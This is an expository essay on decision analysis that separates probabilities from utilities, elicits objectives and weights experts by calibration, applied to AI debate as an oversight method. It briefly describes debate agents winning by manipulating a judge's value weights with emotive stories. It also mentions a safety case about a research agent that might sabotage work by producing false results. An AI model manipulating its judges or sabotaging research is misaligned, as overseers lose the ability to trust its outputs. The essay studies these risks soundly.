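# Decision analysis as a template for separating probabilities from utilities in AI debate

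## What decision analysis keeps apart, and what an AI debate does

Decision analysis is the practice of choosing by stating the options, outcomes, probabilities and utilities separately and then combining them. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, scaled so that options can be ranked by their probability-weighted average utility. Firms, doctors and public agencies use decision analysis when facts are uncertain and aims conflict. The field's professional society celebrated fifty years of decision analysis in 2014, but French and Argyris (2017) point out in *Decision Analysis and Political Processes* that its history could begin earlier, with the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926 or even with Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley.

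In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, human or AI, decides between them. Researchers at OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. When the question is about policy, the judge has to settle both what is likely to happen and how much each outcome matters, and the debate format combines these judgments in one decision. Decision analysts have spent decades trying to separate them, with mixed success, and their experience bears on whether the judge of a policy debate could do the same.

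### Expected utility

The rule for combining the two inputs fits on one line:

EU(a) = Σ p(s) × u(a, s), summed over all states s

Here *a* is an option, *s* is a state of the world (one of the ways the facts might turn out), *p(s)* is the probability of that state, and *u(a, s)* is the utility of the outcome that option *a* produces in it. An option's expected utility is the sum of *p(s)* × *u(a, s)* over all states, and the rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

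An invented case shows the arithmetic. A health regulator must decide whether an AI system may renew prescriptions without a doctor. The system's rate of serious errors is either low or high, and the regulator's experts put the probability of a high rate at p = 0.3. The outcomes differ in two measured attributes, safety and access to medicines. Each attribute gets a score from 0, for the worst level among the possible outcomes, to 1, for the best.

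Keeping the present rules scores 1 on safety and 0 on access, whatever the system's error rate. Approval with a low error rate scores 1 on access and 0.6 on safety, because the system still misses some things a doctor would catch. Approval with a high error rate scores 0 on both, because patients come to harm and the regulator then suspends the system, which removes the gain in access.

To combine the two scores into one utility, the regulator needs value weights. A value weight expresses how much moving one attribute from its worst to its best level matters compared with the same move on the others. Eliciting these weights reliably takes specialized skill. Suppose the regulator weights safety and access equally, at one half each. The regulator then multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and rescales the sum to a range of 0 to 100, which gives a multi-attribute utility for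 every outcome.

| Option and error rate | Safety | Access | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present rules, either rate | 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Approve, low error rate | 0.6 | 1 | 80 |
| Approve, high error rate | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Approval has an expected utility of 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 0 = 56, against a certain 50 for the present rules, so the regulator should approve. If p is the probability of the outcome with utility 0, approval has an expected utility of 80 × (1 − p), which exceeds 50 only when p is below 0.375. Given these utilities, experts who put p at 0.3 and 0.35 disagree about the probability but should both favor approval, while an expert who puts it at 0.4 should favor keeping the present rules.

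A theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954 justifies treating *p* and *u* as distinct. Suppose a person can rank all the options consistently, ignores any state in which both options give the same outcome when comparing two of them, and meets a few further conditions. Then there is exactly one set of probabilities, and one utility scale (fixed except for its zero point and unit), for which the person always prefers the option with the higher expected utility.

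Separating probabilities from utilities depends heavily on the assumption that an outcome is equally good in whatever state it occurs. If access to medicines were worth less simply because the system was error-prone, nobody could tell from a person's choices whether they reflected a lower probability or a lower utility, because choices alone reveal only the product of the two.

Dyer and Smith (2021), in *Innovations in the Science and Practice of Decision Analysis*, credit Savage, along with Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, with making expected utility the dominant normative model of choice under uncertainty. A normative model describes how a rational person would choose. Expected utility is a poor description of how people actually choose, and psychologists have documented violations of it since the 1950s. Decision analysis belongs to a third, prescriptive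 category because it takes people as they are and tries to help them choose better.

Savage derives probabilities and utilities from a complete set of choices. The analyst's client cannot choose yet, so the analyst asks for the probabilities and utilities first and uses them to work towards a choice. Phillips, who has worked this way for more than fifty years, defends the reversal in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*. He argues that the parts identified in the theorems make good building blocks for a model, even when the people supplying them are not the consistent choosers the axioms describe. This defence rests on usefulness, and it doesn't guarantee that the numbers a client states are the ones the client's considered choices would have revealed.

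### Who supplies which number

Savage's theorem concerns a single person who holds both the beliefs and the preferences. In public decisions, analysts commonly take the two from different people, with experts supplying the probabilities and stakeholders or officials supplying the values. The decision analyst Detlof von Winterfeldt justifies this division in *Bridging the gap between science and decision making* (2013) by arguing that every decision rests on the decision maker's beliefs and values, and that the role of science is to shape the beliefs. French and Argyris label the two sides Science and Values. They use "Science" for all knowledge, including economics and the humanities, and chose the label partly because public bodies accept it more readily than talk of "beliefs and preferences".

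Eddy (1990), in *Clinical decision making*, makes a similar separation in medicine. He divides a medical decision into a largely factual estimate of what each course of care would lead to and a more personal comparison of how desirable those outcomes are. He traces some bad decisions to misperceiving the outcomes and others to misperceiving the values that patients place on them. A physician who confuses these two errors will try to correct the wrong one.

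Two arguments support the division. The first is about competence, since a pharmacologist can estimate the prescription system's error rate better than a patient can. The second is about standing, since the same pharmacologist has no special claim to say what easier access is worth to someone who lives two hours from a clinic. Phillips builds the distinction into his procedure by having the analyst ask what expertise the probabilities require and what "potentially different expertise" the value trade-offs require.

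In practice, the roles of experts and stakeholders are less separate than in the scheme. *Managing Potential Health Risks from Electric Powerlines* describes a California analysis of whether to bury or reconfigure power lines to reduce electromagnetic fields, at a time when experts strongly disagreed about whether the fields caused disease at all. The analysts concentrated on how the best choice changed with the probability and seriousness of a hazard, instead of waiting for the experts to agree. They also gave stakeholders computer models in which to enter their own assumptions, so laypeople could change the probabilities as well as the utilities. This was probably sensible given the state of the science, but it shows that asking experts for probabilities and stakeholders for utilities is only a convention. Analysts can keep probabilities and utilities separate without following it.

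Phillips describes a case from early in his career that shows the benefit of the second split most clearly. A British manufacturer's best-selling product, the source of 70 per cent of its revenue, had nearly killed a user. For eleven months the managing director argued for a safer design, and the board turned it down. Phillips interviewed the sales, finance and production managers and built a decision tree with 20 paths for a new design and 30 for the old one. At the next board meeting several directors disputed particular probabilities and financial figures, and the model recalculated the result with their numbers. The old product came out ahead only when three of the changes were combined, and no director believed all three. The board approved the new design at that meeting. The directors never agreed on the inputs, but because the model kept the inputs separate, they could see that they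 didn't need to agree.

Unlike that board, a society often has no shared purpose. French and Argyris report that stakeholder workshops mostly work on how to balance conflicting objectives and seldom use a formal probability model, while statisticians refine the factual side in parallel. People rarely combine the two in a single expected utility calculation, so for public policy the formula is more an ideal than a usual practice. Even when they do, the result is only one input to the political process that makes the decision.

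Decision analysis also doesn't separate probabilities from utilities cleanly. *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* (2015) finds that every formal analysis is subjective in two ways: it takes ethical judgments to set its terms and scientific judgments to carry it out. In the regulator's case, someone had to decide that two attributes were enough, which errors count as serious, and where a "low" rate of serious error becomes a "high" one. Those decisions reflect other people's values, and they helped shape the question that the experts answered with 0.3.

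### How an AI debate reaches a verdict

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced the basic protocol. Two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and training rewards each agent for winning. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that holds, honesty is the best strategy, and a judge can get sound answers to questions far beyond their own ability. Experiments have so far supported this hope only in some settings.

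A debate covers only some of the considerations. Each agent picks the line of argument it expects to survive, so the exchange follows a single path through the tree of everything the two might have said. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the individual moves can still watch one game between two professionals, see who won, and conclude that the winner is probably the stronger player.

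The proposal for AI debate illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. One agent, Alice, proposes Alaska and the other, Bob, proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Warmth matters because the traveller likes it, whereas passport delays are a matter of fact, but the agents move from one to the other without marking the change. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which uses the same example, acknowledges that people's judgments of "better or worse" have factual and value-laden components, and that builders of machine-learning models cannot cleanly separate the two.

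This does no harm when the debate is about a holiday, because the judge is the person who will travel and only the judge's liking for warm weather matters. A judge who rules on the prescription system is in a different position, because it is patients' safety and access that are at stake.

Suppose two judges hear a debate about the system and both decide for the agent that defends the present rules. The first has come to think that a high error rate is as likely as not. With p at 0.5, the value of approval falls to 40, compared with 50 for the present rules. The second still accepts a p of 0.3 but now cares more about safety, weighting it at 0.6 and access at 0.4. This makes the present rules worth 60 and approval 53.2. Suppose an audit of the system then lowers p to 0.25 for both judges. The first should now favor approval, which has risen to 60 against 50, while the second should still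 favor the present rules, by 60 to 57. Someone who knew only the verdicts could not predict this difference or tell whether the audit was worth commissioning.

The agents' incentives make this problem worse. An agent that cannot change the judge's estimate of the error rate can earn the same reward by changing how the judge weighs the outcomes, for example with a vivid story about one patient who died or one who could not get insulin. Irving and colleagues consider letting the judge award a score between −1 and 1 instead of a win or loss, to discourage desperate gambles by the losing side. Such a score would record how strongly the judge favored one side, but not whether the agent had changed the judge's estimate or the weights.

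"AI safety via debate" acknowledges that one can believe in debate for telling cats from dogs in a photograph and doubt it for complex moral questions, where judges may start from mistaken sentiments and refuse to change them. The paper also raises the concern that many judgments require a person to add up several lines of evidence, while a debate follows only one. It suggests that one agent could summarize the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary, and that this would work well when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. Expected utility nearly fits that description, since it is a sum of products and an opponent could challenge it one number at a time.

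### A safety case without value questions

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, excludes questions that involve value judgments. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch covers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. Debate training is supposed to keep the agent honest, and the agent works only on conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development.

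Buhl and colleagues' argument assumes "good human input", meaning that human judgments (or a model's simulation of them) reward correct answers reliably enough. Random mistakes should cancel out during training, but systematic ones do not, and an agent could learn to win with claims that exploit a bias or an emotion. Buhl and colleagues expect people to have less systematic bias about AI research than about other subjects, especially moral and emotional bias. They still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning, and they count good human input among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

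Their proposed check on the judges suggests why values would be harder still. In a field such as mathematics, researchers can compare judges' decisions with known answers and measure the error. There is no known answer for the regulator's equal weights, so if an agent talks a judge into 0.6, nobody can score that as a mistake.

One of the sketch's sample tasks is to improve a training technique by optimising a given measure of effectiveness. That measure is the value input, so only the factual work remains. The question "Should the regulator approve the prescription system?" comes with no value input. "Is the system's serious-error rate above a stated level?" is an empirical question of the general kind that the sketch allows, although it lies outside AI research and judges may have stronger feelings about it than about training techniques.

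The exclusion limits the scope of one safety argument, and Buhl and colleagues do not present it as evidence that debate fails on values. Given current techniques, they do not consider the argument strong even within that scope. They suggest, as one possible improvement, a rule that lets debaters block types of claim that people are likely to get systematically wrong. In a debate about AI research, such a rule might remove an occasional distraction. If it were applied to claims about what matters in the prescription case, the judge would have an error rate but no way to get from it to a decision.

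## Separating ends from means in what people say they value

The regulator in the prescription case scored outcomes on safety and access, but most people at a public hearing would instead ask for a doctor to be involved, shorter waits or lower costs. Some of these are things the speaker ultimately cares about, and others are things the speaker believes will help achieve them. The difference matters to the judge of a debate because evidence can overturn a belief about what helps, but not a judgment about what is ultimately worth having.

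The decision analyst Ralph Keeney developed the usual procedure for telling ends from means. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), he complains that people begin most decisions by looking at the available options and consider their values only when choosing among them. He wants people to first work out what they hope to achieve, then use the answer to judge the options and invent better ones.

### From a wish list to a network

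The analyst first asks each person to list everything they hope the decision will achieve. People should do this alone because, according to Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* column for oil and gas engineers, those in a group anchor on one another's ideas and produce a narrower range. They often run out of ideas within 15 minutes, and Keeney then tells them to double the list. The analyst can help by asking what is good or bad about a particular option, real or imagined. Each item then becomes a verb with an object, so "water quality" becomes "avoid pollution of the aquifer".

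Next the analyst asks why each objective on the list is important. If the answer names another objective, the one on the list is a means objective, which people want because they believe it will bring about something else. The analyst then asks the same question about the new objective. If someone answers that an objective simply matters, it is a candidate for a fundamental objective, which people want for its own sake within the decision at hand.

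Finally, the analyst draws a means-ends network, with an arrow from each means to whatever it serves. Keeney's column describes part of one for an oil pipeline. Following authorized safety procedures helps to ensure sound construction, which reduces accidents in operation. Having fewer accidents reduces loss of life and environmental damage, which are both fundamental objectives. It also keeps the pipeline running, which lowers repair costs and raises revenue. As Bond, Carlson and Keeney explain in *Generating Objectives* (2008), an arrow between two objectives means that achieving one influences how far people achieve the other, so each arrow is a causal claim that can be false.

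Objectives can also be related as part and whole. Fewer deaths and fewer hospital admissions are part of what patient safety means, so no trial is needed to establish the relation. *Techniques for Generating/Eliciting a Hierarchy or Network of Objectives* (2018) lists four questions from a textbook by Clemen and Reilly that help distinguish this relation from the causal one between means and ends. "Why is that important?" leads from a means to the end it serves, and "How can this objective be achieved?" leads from an end to its means. "What do you mean by that?" breaks an objective into its parts, and the fourth question asks what more general objective it belongs to.

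Some career coaches start with a client's ends and then identify the means. Morais and Hariskos (2018), in *Academic coaching and decision analysis*, interviewed seven coaches in Berlin who advise academics. One asks clients to imagine the speech at their 50th birthday and what in it would make them proud, then works back to nearer objectives, such as a management post or a certain salary.

*What Is Structured Decision Making?*, by the consultants Gregory, Long and Ohlson, introduces a form of decision analysis for groups that divides the work between stakeholders and experts. By separating ends from means, it reduces ten things a traveler might say about booking a flight to four objectives: cost, travel time, comfort and safety. It treats the wish for a direct flight as a means to a shorter journey. It puts unease about a new airline under safety, measured in accidents per million take-offs.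 Its illustrative table gives the new airline a range of 0 to 40, with a question mark, against 3.8 and 2.6 for its two rivals, so what sounded like a matter of taste is now an uncertain estimate. The traveler could still reply that unfamiliar airlines are simply unpleasant to fly with, in which case the remark belongs under comfort.

### The belief inside "keep a doctor in the loop"

In the prescription case, the "why" question might produce answers like these:

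| What someone says | Why is that important? | What evidence could test |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a doctor in the loop | Doctors catch errors | Whether doctors catch serious errors that the system misses |
| Keep serious errors rare | Errors harm patients | How many serious errors injure someone |
| Shorten the wait for renewals | Patients run out of medicine while they wait | Whether shorter waits mean fewer missed doses |
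| Protect patients from harm | It matters in itself | Nothing: the chain ends here |
| Give every patient a human decision | Patients are owed one | Nothing: the chain ends here |

Doctor review appears to make patients safer, but it also lengthens the wait, and a patient who runs out of heart medicine while waiting is harmed too. Someone who wants review for the sake of safety is therefore claiming that it prevents more harm than the delay causes, and may have considered only one of those effects.

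Suppose two people at the hearing, Ruth and Daniel, both ask the regulator to keep a doctor in the loop. Ruth thinks review prevents harm. Daniel thinks patients are owed a human decision about their treatment. An analyst can check these answers with a further question: if review turned out to prevent no harm at all, would you still want it? Ruth says no and Daniel says yes. (Plenty of people would say "yes, but less", and for them review is partly a means and partly an end.)

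Ruth's view needs no new attribute. She accepts equal weights on safety and access and a probability of 0.3 for a high error rate, but she gives approval with a low error rate a safety score of 0.4 instead of 0.6 because she thinks doctors catch a great deal. This lowers the utility of that outcome from 80 to 70, so approval has an expected utility of 0.7 × 70 = 49, just below the 50 for the present rules. If a trial found that the system is as safe as a doctor when its error rate is low, the safety score would rise to 1, approval's expected utility would rise to 70, and Ruth should change her mind.

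Daniel's view does need a third attribute, on which the present rules score 1 and approval scores 0 whatever the error rate. Say he gives it a weight of 0.2 and splits the rest equally between safety and access. The present rules are then worth 60. Approval has an expected utility of 44.8 with the original safety score of 0.6, and the trial raises this to 56, so Daniel still favors the present rules after taking account of the evidence. A debate about what doctors catch could be useful to Ruth. It would also bear on safety for Daniel, but no finding about errors could show that his weight of 0.2 was wrong.

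The method relies on people giving their real reasons. *Value-Focused Thinking* warns that many objectives are awkward to discuss in public, so people deliberately hide them. A doctors' association might defend review as a safety measure while also worrying about its members' fees. If it keeps its position after losing the factual argument, safety was probably not its only reason.

### Double counting and proxy measures

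An analyst who skipped the "why" question might give Ruth the same three attributes and weights as Daniel, since both asked for the same thing. Even with the original safety score of 0.6, approval would then beat the present rules only if the probability of a high error rate were below 0.0625, compared with 0.375 in the two-attribute model. The three-attribute model represents Daniel's values correctly, but it counts the same benefit twice for Ruth. The harm that doctors prevent already raises the safety score of the present rules, and the doctor review attribute adds another 0.2 for it.

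Double counting also prevents new evidence from fully correcting a mistaken belief in the model. After the trial, Ruth's three-attribute model would still favor the present rules by 60 to 56, although she no longer had her only reason for wanting review. The trial changed the safety score but could not change the weight, in which the analyst had counted her belief a second time.

Keeney's rule is to leave means objectives out of the evaluation altogether. They still have a use, since each suggests something the decision maker could do. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, imagine a list of 30 objectives of which 19 help in devising options and only 5 enter the formal comparison. A means that slips into the formula can sometimes be detected there. Adding up weighted scores assumes that a gain on one attribute is worth the same whatever the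 levels of the others. Ruth would say that doctor review is worth nothing once the system makes no errors, which breaks that assumption, and *Value-Focused Thinking* treats such a failure as a sign that a means has entered the model as an end or that an end is missing. (Splitting one attribute into several can also inflate its weight, even without any overlap.)

However, people often measure means in place of ends. Harm to patients is hard to count, so a regulator may track the share of renewals that a doctor has reviewed. This is a proxy measure, which records a means as a substitute for the end. Governments have long had the same problem with air pollution. Keeney observes in *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* (MIT Sloan Management Review) that people who draw up air standards usually look at parts per million of each pollutant, although stakeholders also care about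 health, visibility and jobs.

A proxy can improve while the end it stands for doesn't. A doctor who approves two hundred renewals in an afternoon without opening a file would give the regulator a perfect review rate. Using a proxy also mixes factual estimates into the value weights. To say how much a ten-point rise in the review rate is worth, Ruth has to guess how many injuries it would prevent, which is a medical estimate she may be in no position to make. The regulator would do better to ask her how much she values preventing injuries and ask someone else how review affects them.

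Measuring the end directly avoids guessing about causes, but it still requires judgment. *Value-Focused Thinking* compares two ways of measuring loss of life. Counting deaths treats a ten-year-old and an eighty-year-old alike. Counting expected years of life lost gives 66 years for the child and 6 for the older person, which makes preventing the child's death eleven times as important.

### How many of their own objectives people forget

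Asking "why" can only sort objectives that somebody has mentioned. Bond, Carlson and Keeney's 2008 experiments tested how many objectives people mention when a decision matters to them. In each study, MBA students listed their objectives for a choice, ticked the relevant items on a master list of about thirty, and then matched the ticked items to their own lists. Ticked items without a match were objectives the students recognized as their own but had failed to come up with.

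| Decision | Participants | Ticked items they had listed | Ticked items they had missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executive students) | 70 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

People missed objectives that mattered to them. The executive students ranked their top ten objectives a week later, so that they would be less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves, and 35 per cent had not listed the objective they ranked first. The internship students were in the middle of making the decision and had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 for importance on a nine-point scale, against 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

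Bond and colleagues also describe a business case, in which Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each on what the new company Seagate Software should achieve. Together they named 39 specific objectives, and they agreed that the full list represented what the company wanted. On average, each executive had named 14 of the objectives, or 36 per cent, and only one had named more than half.

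Ticking an item takes less thought than writing one, so some students may have ticked whatever sounded reasonable. The importance ratings suggest this isn't the full explanation, since the internship students gave only 2.9 to an objective that the researchers had planted. A more serious limitation is that the studies didn't separate means from ends. The internship list includes both enhancing one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers, and a student who wrote down only the second has arguably forgotten a means, not an end. People could therefore be forgetting well under half of their fundamental objectives. The studies also didn't test whether forgetting objectives led to worse decisions, though it seems unlikely to help.

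The 2010 experiments tested ways to help people identify more of their objectives. After 295 MBA students had listed their objectives for an internship (6.4 on average), the researchers asked them to try again, giving different groups different instructions. Students who only reviewed their lists added about half an objective. Students who first read that most people miss more than half of their important objectives added 2.8, and those who also had to find at least nine more added 4.9. In a separate experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own lists missed 10.8 objectives, compared with 7.9 for students who saw no samples.

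These experiments did not involve debates, but their result for examples is a concern for debate design. A judge who hears two AI agents before writing down any objectives has, in effect, seen a set of sample objectives that the agents chose to help them win. An objective that helps neither agent may never come up. Asking judges or stakeholders to list their own objectives before the first argument would take little effort.

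### Where the "why" question runs out

Whether an objective is a means or an end depends on who holds it. Bond and colleagues give the example of a student who wants to "increase my knowledge", which one person might want only for the higher salary and another because they enjoy knowing things. It also depends on the decision. *Value-Focused Thinking* describes how the US Environmental Protection Agency might try to reduce emissions of carbon monoxide, its concentration in the air, people's exposure to it, or its effects on health. The first three are each a means to the next, but any of the four could be the end, depending on how broad the decision is.

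If the analyst keeps asking "why?", nearly every chain of answers will end at something like a good life, which doesn't help the regulator choose between two sets of prescription rules. Keeney advises stopping at an objective that the options affect and that the decision maker influences mainly through those options. What someone eats for dinner affects their quality of life, but most ways of improving it have nothing to do with dinner. By this standard, "reduce harm to patients from renewed prescriptions" suits the regulator better than "improve public health".

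The rule is workable, but whoever decides where to stop also decides which beliefs people will examine. If the regulator stops at "keep serious errors rare", nobody will ask how many serious errors injure anyone.

Daniel's answer raises a harder problem. In *Protected Values* (1997), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. They traced these values to rules about what a person may do rather than to preferences about what happens. People who hold a protected value tend to care little about the size of a violation and to get angry at the mere suggestion of a trade-off.

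If Daniel holds his view in this way, he may take "why is that important?" as an insult, and any finite weight misstates his position. A weight of 0.2 implies that he should accept a good enough system. After the trial, that would mean accepting approval once the probability of a high error rate fell below 0.25, and he would deny that he should.

Keeney's book came out five years before Baron and Spranca's paper, but his work suggests a reply to it. Keeney counts "ethical principles that must be upheld" among values, so the analyst can record Daniel's principle without asking him to derive it from anything else. Keeney also argues that trade-offs are unavoidable, since one can always pay more to make something safer. *Value-Focused Thinking* treats difficulty in stating a trade-off as a hint that one of the objectives is unclear. An analyst could ask Daniel whether he objects to a machine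 renewing any prescription or to patients having no human to turn to. If he objects to the latter, the regulator could let the system handle renewals and give every patient the right to a doctor's decision on request. That option was not in the original table.

This reply works only if Daniel's objection was less absolute than it sounded. If he really means every renewal, the analyst can enter his principle as a constraint that rules out approval before any calculation, and no debate about the error rate could change his verdict. The regulator would still have to decide whether his constraint should bind patients who would gladly accept a machine's decision, and asking Daniel "why?" again will not settle that.

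## Eliciting probabilities from experts and weighting them by track record

The regulator's calculation also needs a probability. The example used a single figure of 0.3 from the regulator's experts, but experts usually disagree. If one puts the chance of a high error rate at 0.3 and another at 0.5, the average of 0.4 is enough to reverse the regulator's decision, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each expert. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, point out that one person sometimes does better than the group average, but that age, experience and colleagues' opinions rarely predict which one.

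In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology proposed testing the experts. In his classical model, each expert answers calibration questions as well as the questions that matter for the decision. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions, or will soon learn them, but the expert does not. Experts who do well on the calibration questions get more weight. Analysts have used the method on nuclear safety and melting ice sheets, and throughout the volcanic eruption on Montserrat.

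### From three percentiles to a weight

In the standard version, experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each unknown quantity. An expert who answers "4, 12 and 30" thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below 4, a 50% chance that it is below 12, and a 5% chance that it is above 30. These three numbers divide the possible values into four intervals, to which the expert has assigned probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

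The calibration score measures how well those probabilities match the results. Over *N* calibration questions, the analyst counts the share of true answers that fell in each interval, *s*, and compares it with the stated probabilities, *p*, using a quantity called relative information:

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ), summed over the four intervals

I(s, p) is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, 2*N* × I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value from that distribution, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

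Suppose the regulator consults two pharmacologists, Farah and Martin, and gives each of them ten calibration questions.

| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | I(s, p) | 2N × I(s, p) | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farah | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.044 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Martin | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.751 | 15.0 | 0.0018 |

Six of Martin's ten answers fell outside ranges he had been 90 per cent sure of. Farah's score is the highest possible on ten questions, because a perfect score of 1 would require 5 per cent of the answers, or half an answer, to fall below the 5th percentile. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, calculate that a perfect score takes at least 20 questions. They also warn against reading much into moderate differences between scores. In one of their examples, two experts give identical ranges, but four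 of the first expert's medians are exactly right. An answer equal to the median counts towards the interval below it, so the more accurate expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

An expert could stay well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also includes an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. If *rᵢ* is the share of this range that an expert's interval *i* takes up, the information score is Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, while percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15.

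An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cutoff α:

w ∝ calibration × information if calibration ≥ α, and w = 0 otherwise

Suppose Farah's average information score is 0.55 and Martin's is 1.15. His ranges are about half as wide as hers, but multiplying calibration by information gives 0.46 for Farah and 0.002 for Martin, so Farah gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. Cooke intended calibration to dominate, because confidence should not make up for being wrong.

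To set the cutoff, the analyst takes the weighted mixture of experts that each possible cutoff produces, scores it on the calibration questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cutoff with the highest product. This often leaves one or two people with all the weight. In theory, the cutoff also ensures that experts maximize their expected weight in the long run by reporting what they really believe.

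The regulator asks both pharmacologists how many serious errors the system makes in 10,000 renewals, and counts anything over 20 as a high rate. Farah answers 4, 12 and 30, and Martin answers 17, 20 and 24. If the analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each interval, Farah's answers imply a probability of 0.3 that the rate is high, and Martin's imply 0.5. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.4 and approval is worth 48, compared with 50 for the present rules. With performance weights, the probability is 0.30 and approval is worth 56, so the choice of weights determines the decision.

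The analyst should average the experts' probabilities, not their percentiles. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example in which 48 experts estimated, for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples taken by inspectors had tested positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200. Averaging the experts' medians gave 533, whereas averaging their probabilities gave a distribution with a median close to 200.

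### Finding questions with known answers

A good calibration question has the same format as the real question and draws on the same knowledge. Hemming and colleagues add that experts should not be able to guess the answer easily, and that at least two specialists should review the questions for fairness. Questions about the near future are best, because nobody can look up the answers.

The World Health Organization (WHO) used the method to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016) gives some of the calibration questions. Experts had to estimate the rate of laboratory-confirmed Campylobacter infection that a forthcoming European report would give for 2012, and the mean level of lead in the blood of children in Nigeria, as stated in a United Nations review. For the prescription system,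 the regulator could ask experts about dosing errors in pharmacy audits that are finished but not yet public.

Cooke originally recommended eight to ten calibration questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a full-day workshop with no more than 35 questions of real interest. Writing calibration questions takes time and specialist help. According to Cooke and colleagues, the organizers of a 2018 ice-sheet study spent longer agreeing on the best set than producing the questions.

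### Performance on questions the weights have not seen

Most experts do badly on these tests. Cooke and colleagues collected 49 studies from after 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In the WHO study, where the experts worked remotely and were new to the method, only 4 of the 72 scored above 0.05. Those who gave narrower ranges also tended to be less calibrated, with a rank correlation of −0.40. A debate judge who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge could therefore favor the less calibrated expert.

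Averaging experts' judgments helps even when the individual experts perform poorly. Aspinall and colleagues found that equal-weight averages of the WHO panels were acceptably calibrated, because the experts' errors went in different directions and the combined ranges were wide. But these averages were also vaguer, with an average information score of 0.51, compared with 1.56 for individual experts and 1.14 for performance-weighted panels. Performance weighting therefore has to be compared with a simple average that is already fairly reliable.

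Judging the weights only on the questions that produced them would be circular. The ideal test would use the questions the study was meant to answer, but their answers rarely become known, which is why experts were consulted. Cooke and colleagues used cross-validation instead. They set the weights with 80 per cent of a study's calibration questions, tested the combined forecast on the other 20 per cent, and repeated this for every possible split. A study with ten calibration questions has 45 such splits, each leaving two questions for the test.

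Performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would happen about twice in ten million times. The gain came from narrower ranges, as the average calibration score was slightly lower for performance weights, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5.

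This comparison uses the same product that determines the weights, so it somewhat favors the method. The distance between the median forecast and the truth is a more neutral measure. Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging the experts' medians was typically 1.46 times the error from an equal-weight combination of their distributions, and 1.65 times the error from a performance-weighted one. These ratios suggest that performance weights reduced the error by only about 12 per cent compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and combining their distributions, which requires no calibration questions.

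Cross-validation also shows how unstable the weights can be. The 2018 ice sheet study had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, and there are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight in at least one of these splits, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any specific set of weights.

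They also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. For each of the 49 studies, they created 1,000 scrambled panels, in which each made-up expert received a randomly chosen real expert's answer to each question. If the differences between experts were only noise, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed 95 per cent of the scrambled averages in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that noise might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

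Scrambling leaves an equal-weight combination unchanged, since the same answers are still in the pool. The result therefore counts against the assumption behind equal weighting, that nobody can tell better experts from worse ones. But the test used only calibration questions, so it shows that skill carries over from one calibration question to another, but not that it carries over to the question the regulator cares about.

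### What the critics dispute

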